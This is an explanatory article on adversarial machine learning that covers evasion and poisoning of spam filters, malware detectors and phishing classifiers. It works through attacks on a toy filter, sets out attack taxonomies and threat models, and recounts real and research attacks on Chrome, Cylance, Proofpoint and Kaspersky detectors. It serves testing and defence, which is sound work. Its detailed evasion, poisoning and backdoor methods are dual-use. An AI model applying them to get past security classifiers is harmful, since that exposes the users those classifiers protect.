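# Evasion and poisoning of learned classifiers, and how to test for them

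## What a learned classifier is and how data can be used against it

A learned classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class using a rule derived from examples. Mail services use classifiers to separate spam from legitimate mail, security products use them to detect malicious files, and photo software uses them to name what a picture shows. Some people gain when a classifier is wrong, such as a spammer whose message reaches the inbox or a virus author whose file passes the scanner. They can attack the classifier through its data, usually without breaking into the computer that runs it, because the classifier has to accept messages and files from strangers and often has to learn from them too.

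In evasion, the attacker shapes an input so that an already trained classifier misclassifies it. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker adds or alters training data so that the classifier trained on it makes the errors the attacker wants. Adversarial machine learning is the study of both attacks and the defences against them.

### Features, scores and errors

Before a spam filter classifies an email, software turns the message into a list of numbers called features. Often there is one feature for each word in the vocabulary, with the value 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not. This representation discards word order and most of the meaning.

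The classifier computes a score from the features and compares it with a threshold. In a linear classifier, the simplest kind, each feature has a weight. The classifier adds up the weights of the words present in the message, adds a constant called the bias, and blocks the message if the total exceeds the threshold. Neural networks compute the score in a far more complicated way, but they usually end with the same comparison.

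The weights come from training. The designer collects a training set of past inputs, each paired with its correct class (the label). A learning algorithm then looks for the weights that give the smallest loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's answers are from the labels. Naive Bayes, the method behind many early spam filters, gets its weights by counting. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives a word's weight as the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. A word that is more common in legitimate mail therefore gets a negative weight, and its presence lowers the score.

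A filter can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a harmful input that the filter lets through, and a false positive is a harmless input that it blocks. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail, and raising it does the reverse. Accuracy, the share of all inputs classified correctly, doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

### A small spam filter under attack

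One example is a linear filter with a five-word vocabulary, a bias of −1.0 and a threshold of zero. Its weights are +2.0 for "prize", +1.5 for "click", −1.4 for "meeting", −0.8 for "regards" and −0.5 for "invoice".

| Words in the message | Sum | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| meeting, regards | −1.0 − 1.4 − 0.8 | −3.2 | delivered |
| prize, click | −1.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 | +2.5 | blocked |
| prize, click, meeting, regards, invoice | +2.5 − 1.4 − 0.8 − 0.5 | −0.2 | delivered |

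The last row is an evasion. The spammer has added three harmless words, perhaps in small print at the bottom, and the prize offer is as legible as before. All three words are needed, since "meeting" and "regards" alone would leave the score at +0.3. The filter has not malfunctioned. The weight of −1.4 for "meeting" is correct because legitimate mail mentions meetings more often than spam does, but spammers can use the word too.

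Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, named only two ways to get past a filter of this type, which are to add more good words or use fewer bad ones. The second also works on the toy filter. If the spammer writes "pr1ze", which isn't in the filter's vocabulary, the +2.0 drops out and the score falls to +0.5. Adding one "regards" then gets the message past the filter. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the known attacks on working spam filters mostly disguise the spam-like content or add content that is not typical of spam.

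Poisoning would change the weights themselves. Suppose the filter sets them by counting words in 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and "prize" occurs in 74 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones. The word is 7.4 times as common in spam, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2.0, which is the weight above. An attacker then adds 69 messages to the training set, making up about 3% of it, each containing "prize" and labelled "legitimate". The word now occurs in 79 of the 1,069 messages labelled legitimate, or 7.4%, the same rate as in spam. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so "prize" no longer counts against a message. "Prize click" now scores about +0.5, so the filter still blocks it, but the spammer can get it through by adding a single "regards" instead of the three words needed before.

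False labels of this sort could occur wherever users supply the labels. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on mail that Hotmail users had volunteered to sort, and noted that some users may mislabel messages on purpose. An attacker can also mislead a filter without false labels. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless mail reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two texts are identical to a filter that only counts words, so if it retrains on the harmless one before the campaign starts, it learns to pass the pitch too.

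The weights can also move the opposite way. Spam stuffed with ordinary words, correctly labelled as spam, raises the weights of those words until the filter starts to block real mail. Stern, Mason and Shepherd tried this in 2004. In their two tests the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%, by the account of Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*

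### Why test accuracy misses this

Designers normally judge a classifier on a test set of labelled examples, which come from the same source as the training data but aren't used in training. If the classifier gets 97% of them right, designers expect it to get about 97% of future inputs right. They are assuming that training data and later data come from the same probability distribution, an assumption Barreno and colleagues call stationarity. The learning algorithm relies on it too, because a small loss on the training set is useful only if future inputs resemble the training set.

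Test accuracy estimates how often the classifier is right about an input drawn at random. An opponent deliberately breaks the assumption that inputs are drawn this way. A spammer starts with a message that the filter blocks and looks for any variant that still sells the product and scores below the threshold. One such variant is enough, and it may be so improbable in ordinary mail that a test set of 10,000 messages contains nothing like it.

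*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) tested a naive Bayes spam filter with and without an attacker, using 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. On the unaltered mail, the filter missed 94 spams and wrongly blocked 2 legitimate messages. A simulated spammer with access to the filter's weights then added up to 20 words to each spam, and the filter missed all 481. It still wrongly blocked only 2 legitimate messages, so its overall accuracy fell from 96.7% to 83.3%. A filter that catches no spam can still have fairly high accuracy when most of the mail is legitimate.

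A filter that does better on an ordinary test can be easier to evade. Lowd and Meek found this when they compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which has the same form (weights and a threshold) but a different training method. With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam, so it was the better filter by ordinary evaluation. The researchers then probed each filter with test messages to find 1,000 words that lowered the score, and added words from this list to each blocked spam until it got through or they had added 100. This got 62.5% of the spam that naive Bayes had been blocking past that filter, compared with 99.8% for the maximum entropy filter. Training had given the maximum entropy filter some very large negative weights, which helped on ordinary mail but also meant that an attacker could lower the score sharply with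 a few words. The most effective word moved a typical blocked spam nearly two thirds of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for the best word against naive Bayes.

Testing a classifier on randomly disturbed data can also miss failures that an attacker could find. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes a small network trained to read handwritten digits, which made 1.64% errors on the test set and none on its training images. The researchers then computed a slight change to each training image, chosen to make the network fail. With an average change of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, the network got every image wrong. Larger random noise, of 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors. The researchers explained that the failures sit in small pockets around ordinary images, which random sampling almost never hits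 but a directed search finds easily.

Methods exist for keeping a classifier up to date as its inputs change over time, but Dalvi and colleagues point out that they do not allow for changes that depend on the classifier itself. Spammers, for example, change their messages to get past the current filter.

An ordinary test can also miss poisoning if the designer splits one contaminated collection into training and test sets. Both sets then contain false labels, so when the classifier repeats the planted error, the test marks it correct.

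This leads to the claim that a classifier with opponents needs separate testing, on data made to defeat it. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, argues that where security is at stake, machine learning can succeed only if somebody has carefully checked how well it withstands data made to mislead it. The demonstrations above show that ordinary accuracy may not reveal a classifier's weakness to attacks. They do not show that the attacks are practical, or that a special test would predict how a classifier fares against real opponents. Lowd and Meek also found an easy remedy. When they retrained both filters with 5,000 messages that included the doctored spam, the filters blocked as much spam as before, with or without the added words. That helps only as long as the filter's owner retrains faster than spammers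 find new words, which Lowd and Meek said they assumed and hoped would happen.

### Where the question came from

The problem of data being used against a learned classifier first arose with spam filters. In 2003 Graham reported a filtering rate above 99.7% and said that the spammers' tricks were not working. He also argued that adding good words to spam should fail, because the words that mark mail as innocent are the names of the recipient's friends and the terms of the recipient's work. These differ for each recipient, and a spammer has no way to know them.

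Graham-Cumming tested this at a conference at MIT in January 2004. Random words added to a short spam were nearly useless, and 0.04% of the altered messages got through. Feedback changed the result. Graham-Cumming put a remote image in each message, so that the sender would learn when one had arrived, sent 10,000 spams to a single user, and trained a second filter on the outcomes. That filter picked out a small set of words that could get a spam delivered. So the spammer can learn the private vocabulary after all, though the method is laborious and fails once the mail program stops loading remote images. In 2006 Graham-Cumming's verdict on the published attacks was that they were real, but either impractical or possible to defeat. (Graham-Cumming calls all of them "poisoning", including the mere addition of words to a spam, which in the usage adopted here is evasion.)

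Later in 2004, Dalvi and colleagues treated the contest as a game and built a filter that anticipates the spammer's best move. In experiments, it brought the number of missed spams back down from 481 to 93, but this assumed that each side knows the other's costs and options. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) objected that real attackers seldom know the classifier perfectly, and worked out how much an attacker could learn by sending it queries.

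*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) examined the security of learning systems in general, with network intrusion detection as its main example, and classified the possible attacks in a scheme that later work still uses. In 2012, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* extended poisoning attacks from simple anomaly detectors to support vector machines, one of the standard classifiers at the time.

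Many researchers still hoped that only linear classifiers had this weakness. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious examples. They admitted that they had no rigorous explanation for this apparent robustness. Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns* that Biggio and colleagues soon evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, by using gradient descent to lower the classifier's score. Šrndić and Laskov used the same attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too, and that the first attack had succeeded so rarely because it was weak.

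Szegedy and colleagues reported their results on image recognition in December 2013 and called the doctored images "adversarial examples". The changes were often too small for a person to notice, and many of the images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. The finding drew far more attention than the spam work had, and many later papers date the field from it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that even classifiers with excellent test results were not learning the concepts that determine the correct label. It added that linear classifiers have the same problem, although people had often thought it was specific to deep networks. Research on adversarial examples continues with papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which concerns the type of network long standard for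 images.

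## Telling evasion, poisoning and exploratory integrity attacks apart

A tester has to name an attack before testing for it, because the name determines which data to tamper with and which errors to count. Most of the names come from a taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2006 and developed further in 2010. Huang and colleagues extended it in 2011. Later authors sometimes used the same terms with different meanings, and "exploratory" has caused the most confusion.

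### Three properties of an attack

The taxonomy describes an attack by its influence, the security violation it causes and its specificity.

Influence describes whether the attacker affects training. In a causative attack, the attacker controls some of the training data and so affects what the classifier learns. In an exploratory attack, the attacker doesn't affect training and can only send inputs to the trained classifier.

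The violation is the kind of damage an attack does. In an integrity violation, harmful inputs pass as harmless (false negatives) and reach whatever the classifier was protecting. In an availability violation, the classifier makes so many errors, usually false alarms, that it becomes unusable. Huang and colleagues added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses the classifier's responses to infer confidential information, such as whether a certain person's record was in the training data.

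Specificity is how many inputs the attacker cares about. A targeted attack concerns one input or a few, such as a single spam message that has to get through. An indiscriminate attack succeeds with any error of the kind the attacker wants. Barreno and colleagues call this property a spectrum because attacks can fall anywhere in between.

The three properties vary independently. The original scheme therefore has eight classes of attack, and adding privacy brings the number to twelve.

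The definition of an integrity violation assumes that one class is harmful and the other harmless, which doesn't suit a classifier that tells cats from buses. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, count any misclassification as an integrity violation. The term "false negative" can also mislead, because it depends on which class the designer calls positive. Barreno and colleagues call the harmful class positive. But *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), a user study, describes integrity attacks as attempts to cause false positives. That is right for a face-recognition door lock, where a match is positive and admitting an intruder is a false positive, but wrong for a spam filter, since most people call spam the positive class. Test reports can avoid the problem by naming the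 error, for example "malicious files that the detector passed".

### The attack as a game

Barreno and colleagues also describe an attack as a game between a defender and an attacker. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, it has four steps:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, H.
2. The attacker, who may know H, chooses a procedure A(train) for tampering with the training data and a procedure A(eval) for tampering with the inputs that the classifier will judge later.
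3. The defender collects a training set, including whatever A(train) has put into it, and runs H on it. The result is the classifier f.
4. New inputs arrive, including those that A(eval) has produced, and f assigns each one to a class.

An exploratory attack uses only A(eval), while a causative attack uses A(train) and often A(eval). An ordinary accuracy test is the same game without either. For the toy spam filter described earlier, adding "meeting", "regards" and "invoice" to a blocked message is an example of A(eval), and planting 69 messages with false labels is an example of A(train).

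Barreno and colleagues score the game with a cost function C(x, f(x), y), which gives the damage when the classifier labels an input x as f(x) and the correct class is y. They add up the cost over all the inputs. The violation and the specificity determine the form of C. In the simplest integrity attack, C is 1 for every harmful input that f passes and 0 for everything else, so the total is the number of misses. For an availability attack, C could be 1 for every harmless input that f blocks. In a targeted attack, C is 0 except on the few inputs that matter to the attacker.

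Barreno and colleagues assume for simplicity that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, but real attackers may gain less. For example, a spammer who heavily disguises a message may get it delivered and still sell little, because the disguise puts off buyers.

The procedure A(eval) can use whatever the attacker knows of the training data and f. One way to learn about f is to send it inputs and observe its outputs, which Barreno and colleagues call probing. They treat probing as optional. An attacker who already knows enough about the algorithm and its data may find a damaging input without sending any queries.

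### What "exploratory integrity attack" means

An exploratory integrity attack is any attempt to get harmful inputs past a classifier without influencing its training. In 2011, Huang and colleagues called it the most frequently studied kind of attack, and it includes most of what people now call evasion.

Despite the name, an exploratory integrity attack need not involve any exploration. Barreno and colleagues give as one example a 2002 attack by Tan and others on stide, an intrusion detector. Stide learns which short sequences of system calls (requests that a program makes to the operating system) occur in normal use, and treats unfamiliar ones as suspicious. Tan's group rewrote two known exploits to achieve the same ends through different system calls. In the new versions, the shortest sequence that never occurs in normal use was longer than the window stide examines at one time, so every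 window looked normal. To plan this, an attacker needs to know the window length and what normal use looks like, but does not have to query the detector.

Evasion differs slightly from an exploratory integrity attack. Evasion involves shaping an input, but an attacker can also look for a harmful input that the classifier already passes and send it unchanged. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who has no preference among several campaigns and tries them all to see which gets through. If the spammer changes none of the messages, this is an exploratory integrity attack but not evasion. Testers who only modify inputs that the classifier detects will not find these blind spots.

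Some evasion also falls outside the class of exploratory integrity attacks. An attacker may shape an input to cause a false alarm, which violates availability. Barreno and colleagues describe a hypothetical intrusion prevention system that blocks any host that sends attacks. An attacker sends attack traffic with an innocent host's address faked as the sender, and the system blocks that host. Barreno and colleagues found few real attacks of this type on learning systems, and suspected that someone who wants to cause an outage has easier ways to do it.

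Some later texts use "exploratory" more narrowly, for attacks that extract information. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) divides attacks into exploratory, evasion and poisoning, and its exploratory attacks try to recover training data or the model's parameters. *Attacks, Defenses, And Tools* (2022) makes the same division. In *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), an exploratory attacker with black-box access tries to learn as much as possible about the model. Tabassi and colleagues keep the broad sense, applying "exploratory" to all attacks on a finished model, whether they evade it or extract information from it. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risk, does the same.

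The narrow sense may go back to Huang and colleagues. Their list of definitions describes exploratory attacks as using techniques such as probing "to discover information about" the detector or its training data. A few lines later they give the broad definition, under which the attacker doesn't influence the classifier but can send it inputs. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) treats the two senses as stages of one attack, in which the attacker first gathers information about the system and then uses it to craft inputs that evade detection. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, also presents reverse engineering a classifier as preparation for evasion.

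In a test report, "the classifier withstood exploratory attacks" could mean that testers failed to get malware past the classifier, or only that they failed to copy the model. Failure to copy the model is weak evidence that malware can't get past it.

### Six attacks on one spam filter

The table classifies six attacks on a spam filter that its owner retrains regularly on new mail. Most are examples that Barreno and colleagues or Huang and colleagues discuss.

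| What the attacker does | Influence | Violation | Specificity | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds harmless words to one blocked spam until it gets through | Exploratory | Integrity | Targeted | Evasion |
| Sends 20 different spams unchanged and keeps using those that arrive | Exploratory | Integrity | Indiscriminate | Search for a blind spot |
| Sends masses of mail with pictures, so that slow image analysis holds up everyone's messages | Exploratory | Availability | Indiscriminate | Denial of service |
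| Queries the filter to find out whether it trained on a certain email | Exploratory | Privacy | Targeted | Membership inference |
| Sends harmless mail with the same words as a planned spam, so that the filter learns to pass the spam | Causative | Integrity | Targeted | Poisoning |
| Sends spam containing a whole dictionary, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail | Causative | Availability | Indiscriminate | Poisoning |

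The term "poisoning" covers both integrity and availability attacks because it describes the attacker's method, whatever the purpose. The dictionary attack becomes targeted if the attacker uses only words likely to occur in one expected message, such as a competitor's offer to a customer.

Backdoors are harder to classify. The attacker plants training examples that teach the classifier to err whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present, and later sends spam containing the trigger. This is a causative integrity attack that uses both A(train) and A(eval), because the spam gets through only as a result of what happened in training. It looks like evasion because a specially shaped input fools a finished classifier. A tester who is unsure can train a second classifier on clean data and send it the same input. If the clean classifier blocks the input and the suspect one passes it, the training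 data is the likely cause. If both pass it, the attacker didn't need the poisoning.

Poisoning can also make a detector miss a later attack that the attacker doesn't disguise. Huang and colleagues studied a detector that learns a network's normal traffic pattern and flags unusual surges. Their simulated attacker sent extra traffic along one route, a little more each week, until the retrained detector accepted large volumes there as normal. The attacker then flooded that route. Huang and colleagues call the share of floods that the detector missed "evasion success", although the method was poisoning. By the definitions used here, the method is a causative integrity attack, and a test that only altered the final flood would not have found it.

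The third difficulty is that evasive inputs may end up in the training data. Suppose that "meeting" occurs in 25 of 1,000 spam messages and in 101 of 1,000 legitimate ones, which gives it a weight of −1.4. A spammer sends 85 messages containing both "prize" and "meeting", and all of them get past the filter. If the recipients mark them as spam and the filter retrains, "meeting" becomes about equally common in both classes and its weight rises to 0. The trick stops working, but the filter becomes more likely to block legitimate mail about meetings. If nobody corrects the filter and it learns the 85 messages as legitimate, the weight of "meeting" falls to −1.9 and the weight of "prize" falls from +2.0 to −0.2.

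The spammer did the same thing in both cases and perhaps never thought about retraining. In a single round of the game, the attack is exploratory. Barreno and colleagues also consider a repeated game, in which inputs from one round can enter the next round's training data, and there the same messages have a causative effect. A tester therefore has to find out whether the classifier retrains, on which inputs, and who labels them.

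### How NIST sorts the same attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to settle the vocabulary. Its 2019 draft, by Tabassi and colleagues, still treated "causative attack" as a synonym for poisoning. NIST withdrew that draft in March 2023 in favour of a new series. The series' 2025 edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, shares the title *Adversarial Machine Learning* with the paper by Huang and colleagues but uses a different scheme for classifying attacks.

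Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, which includes classifiers, from generative AI. They sort attacks on predictive systems by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The stages are training and deployment, which roughly replace "causative" and "exploratory". The goals are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Specificity is no longer a separate property and appears mainly in names such as "targeted poisoning".

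The greatest change is in the capabilities, which the older scheme dealt with mostly by asking whether the attacker could influence training. Vassilev and colleagues list six:

- control of some of the training data;
- control of the model's parameters;
- control of the inputs at deployment;
- control of the source code;
- access to the model through queries;
- a "label limit", which is really a restriction and says whether the attacker can choose the labels of the poisoned examples.

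This covers attackers who never touch the training data, such as a supplier who delivers a model with a hidden rule already in it. It also makes backdoors easier to classify. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and deployment inputs, though an attacker who controls the source code can plant one too.

Each type of attack has an identifier, which testers can cite in a report to make clear which attacks they tried. Evasion is NISTAML.022 and black-box evasion is NISTAML.025. Backdoor poisoning is NISTAML.023, targeted poisoning is NISTAML.024, and data poisoning that makes a classifier unusable is NISTAML.013. The slow image analysis in the table above would probably come under "energy-latency" attacks, NISTAML.014. The search for a spam message that passes unchanged has no obvious identifier, because Vassilev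 and colleagues define evasion as modifying an input. The older term "exploratory integrity attack" is therefore still useful.

NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition on November 9, 2026 and invited comments until December 18. The draft concentrates on agentic systems (AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions) and indexes attacks on them separately. It keeps the arrangement by stage, goal, capability and knowledge. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) also changed "AI" to "SI", for "Super Intelligence", so a search for the older wording may miss the draft. Until the new edition is final, the 2025 identifiers are safer to cite for a classifier.

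### What a threat model has to state

The name of an attack doesn't indicate how strong the attacker is. A spammer who can read the filter's weights and one who can only guess at them may both attempt evasion, and a filter could withstand one and fail against the other. A description of an attack therefore also needs a threat model, which is a written statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits.

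Researchers usually divide an attacker's knowledge into three levels. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but may be able to send inputs and see the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. They might know a neural network's design but not its weights, or which features a malware detector computes but not which files it was trained on. "Grey-box" is therefore too vague on its own for a threat model. Huang and colleagues suggest stating separately what the attacker knows about the learning algorithm, the features and the data.

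How much knowledge to assume an attacker has is a matter of judgement. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, from cryptography, a system's security should not depend on keeping secret what an attacker could realistically find out. Huang and colleagues conclude that designers should assume the attacker knows the learning algorithm. They are also wary of relying on secret features, since many features are in common use and an attacker can approximate others. They think it more reasonable to assume that the data stays at least partly secret, because organisations often protect user data anyway.

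They also warn that a test may be too pessimistic if it assumes an attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data, since that attacker can reconstruct the classifier exactly. Vassilev and colleagues accept that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but recommend them for testing the worst case. Secrecy may also protect a classifier less than it appears to. Tabassi and colleagues explain that an attacker who can only send queries can train a substitute model on the answers, study it in full, and often use the inputs that fool it against the original.

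Limits on what the attacker can change take two main forms. In what Huang and colleagues call an insertion model, the attacker can add a small number of examples with any content. This suits spam, because a spammer writes entire messages but controls only a fraction of the mail. The tester measures the attack by the number of messages. In an alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the examples, but only by a limited amount. This suits the network detector, where each example is the traffic in one period and other people produce most of it. The tester measures this attack by the size of the change.

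The features also limit what an attacker can do. A spammer controls the text of an email but not the information that mail servers add in transit. In a filter that only records which words are present, each word can do only limited damage, but a single message can contain thousands of them. The network detector had only 54 features, one per link, but the attacker could change a few of them enormously, up to the link's capacity. Limiting the attacker to ten changed features, for example, would therefore have very different effects in the two systems.

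Whether a poisoning attack is realistic can depend on who controls the labels. Huang and colleagues considered a spam filter for individuals and small organisations. They thought users were unlikely to mislabel their own mail deliberately and would be hard to trick into marking spam as legitimate. Getting users to mark a strange but harmless message as spam seemed easier. The researchers therefore studied an availability attack rather than integrity attacks that needed false "legitimate" labels. They noted that webmail is different because many of its users may be malicious. So the 69 false labels in the toy example are plausible for a large webmail service but not for a filter that one person trains.

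### A threat model for a malware detector

The following example uses an imaginary detector that runs on company laptops. It computes features from each program file, such as which system functions the program calls, and quarantines files that score above a threshold. Its maker retrains it every month.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | To get one particular malicious program past the detector (integrity, targeted) |
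| Knowledge | The attacker knows the learning algorithm and the types of feature, but not the weights or the training files (grey-box) |
| Access to the detector | The attacker owns a copy and can scan any number of files, but sees only "clean" or "malicious" |
| Access to training | The attacker can upload files to a public service from which the maker collects samples, and can supply up to 0.1% of the training set |
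| Labels | The maker's analysts assign them, and the attacker cannot choose them |
| Limits on changes | The attacker can change any part of the malicious file, as long as it still runs and does its damage |
| Out of scope | Dishonest employees of the maker, theft of the model, privacy attacks |

A real threat model would give a reason for each entry. Scanning is unlimited because the detector runs on the attacker's own machine. If it ran on the maker's servers, the maker could count queries and cut off a suspicious customer, and a limit of perhaps a few thousand would be defensible. The 0.1% figure is invented, but a maker could estimate the real one by counting the training files that come from sources anyone can upload to.

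Given these entries, the tester should try to disguise detected malware using only the detector's "clean" and "malicious" answers, and then again knowing the feature types. A white-box test would show how much the detector depends on keeping its weights secret. For poisoning, the tester should insert specially made files with correct labels, up to 0.1% of the training data. A test with false labels would go beyond this threat model, but might be worth running if the analysts rely on automatic tools that an attacker could deceive.

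An attacker who wants the detector to quarantine a competitor's product has a different goal and needs malicious files that resemble that product. Writing a separate threat model for this attacker is simpler than covering both attackers in one.

### Measuring performance as the attacker gets stronger

A threat model may assume a single attack strength, such as 0.1% of the training set, but the strength of future attackers is usually uncertain. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first appeared in 2014) proposed a framework for measuring at the design stage how much possible attacks would reduce a classifier's performance, and used it on three real applications. The drop is easiest to see in a security evaluation curve, which plots the classifier's performance against the attacker's strength.

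Biggio and Roli give a general form for the attack behind each point of the curve. The attacker looks for the altered data D′ that maximises A(D′, θ), where A measures how well the attack serves the attacker's goal and θ is what the attacker knows. The choice is limited to Φ, the set of alterations the attacker can make. Goal, knowledge and limits are the main entries of a threat model. To draw the curve, the tester enlarges Φ step by step, for example by allowing a bigger change to each input or more poisoned examples, and repeats the attack each time. Changing θ gives a separate curve for each level of knowledge.

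The toy filter is small enough to work this out by hand. In this example, half of the spam contains only "prize" and scores +1.0, and the other half contains "prize" and "click" and scores +2.5. The strength of the attack is the number of different harmless words the spammer adds from "meeting", "regards" and "invoice". An informed spammer knows the weights and adds the most effective words first, while an uninformed one picks them at random.

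| Words added | Spam blocked, informed spammer | Spam blocked, uninformed spammer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 83% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary testing produces only the first row. The other rows show that keeping the weights secret helps against a spammer who adds one word but makes no difference when the spammer adds two or three. They also show that performance can hold steady and then collapse, so a test with two added words would not reveal the collapse at three.

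Curves are especially useful for comparing classifiers, because they can cross. Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter, for example, beat naive Bayes on ordinary mail but did worse when the attacker could add up to 100 words. Somewhere between 0 and 100 words, naive Bayes probably became the better filter. To choose between them, the owner would need to know where the curves cross and how many words spammers are likely to add.

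Each point on a curve also depends on the tester's attack. A stronger attack within the same limits can only lower the classifier's measured performance, so a flat curve may mean either that the classifier is robust or that the attack was weak. For example, Šrndić and Laskov's weak first attack on their PDF detector would have produced an almost flat curve.

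## Deciding whether a classifier needs testing

Drawing security evaluation curves takes time and skill, and some classifiers will never be attacked. Before paying for a test, an owner will want to know how often attackers target deployed classifiers and what they do. Public evidence shows that criminals do evade classifiers, mostly with simple tricks, but nobody knows how often. Many of the best-documented cases are demonstrations by researchers.

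### Attacks by criminals

Some of the best evidence concerns phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined the July 2022 logs of a commercial phishing detector. The detector runs several image classifiers on a screenshot of each page, for example to recognise logos and login forms, and combines the results into a phishing score. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends those with an inconclusive score to human analysts. That month it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 to the analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that looked like attempts to mislead the detector.

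The phishers used simple tricks: they changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. (Some pages used more than one trick.) Many of these changes stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades. The researchers saw no sign that the phishers had used gradients, which most academic attacks on neural networks rely on. A gradient shows how to change each part of an input to lower the classifier's score fastest, but computing it requires the model or a copy of it.

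The other 4,500 pages had received inconclusive scores for reasons unrelated to evasion, such as a new logo that was missing from the training data. So only about 2% of the pages reviewed looked like evasion. But the sample contains only pages with inconclusive scores. A page that fully evaded the detector would have scored low and passed without review. The study therefore can't show how often phishers succeed, or whether the most successful ones use more advanced methods.

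*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people in China defeated the face recognition protecting a government tax system in 2018. They animated high-definition photos of other people with a deepfake app and used a modified phone to feed the animations to the software instead of the camera's picture. With the false identities, their shell company issued fake tax invoices. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) puts the proceeds at $77 million. Eykholt and colleagues call the method closer to brute force than to the attacks in research papers, but they count it as real evasion.

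There is less evidence of poisoning. Google described attempts to skew Gmail's spam classifier in 2018. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also lists a poisoning case involving VirusTotal, which scans files uploaded by the public. Raff and colleagues, who drew mainly on the same catalogue, found no real example of poisoning by an attacker with partial or no knowledge of the model. They left out cases that relied on human effort alone, such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to write racist tweets in 2016. This exclusion narrows the search considerably, because people can poison a spam filter just by mislabelling emails by hand.

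### Demonstrations by researchers

Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), attacked the phishing classifier built into Google's Chrome browser. Because it ran on users' own computers, the researchers could examine its workings with ordinary debugging tools. It was a linear classifier with 2,130 weighted rules, which converted the sum of the weights into a score between 0 and 1 and treated anything from 0.5 up as suspicious. Google had concealed the features in these rules by storing only their hashes, codes that nobody can directly reverse, so the researchers hashed millions of likely words and web addresses and looked for matches. They recovered about 81% of the 1,009 features, and no single search took longer than a night.

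They then took 100 recent phishing pages and added features with negative weights, much as a spammer adds good words. All 100 pages got past Chrome. Using only features of the page's structure, they needed 2.2 additions on average and never more than six. Adding six terms to the text of one fake bank login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. A phisher could hide such terms from the victim by making them the same colour as the background. Removing suspicious features also worked on every page.

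The classifier's place in Chrome made the weakness worse. Chrome first checked a page's address against its blocklists and ran the classifier only if there was no match. It then asked Google's servers for a final decision only if the score was high, so a page that evaded the classifier also escaped the servers' more thorough analysis. According to *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, Chrome's detections also feed a blocklist that protects most other mainstream browsers, so a miss in Chrome can affect people who don't use it. Google later added a neural network that classifies images of pages, but Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) bypassed that version too in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*.

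Raff and colleagues and Eykholt and colleagues describe three further demonstrations against security products:

| Target | What the researchers did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance's malware detector (2019) | Extracted a list of trusted software from the product and copied text associated with it into malicious files | The detector passed the files. The maker's fix reportedly included a more robust model |
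| Proofpoint's spam filter (2019) | Collected the scores that the product wrote into email headers, trained a copy of the model on them, and designed messages to fool the copy | The messages evaded the model, but the product's other defences still worked |
| Kaspersky's malware detector | The company's own researchers queried the detector about many files and trained a copy on the answers | Malicious samples designed to fool the copy also fooled the original |

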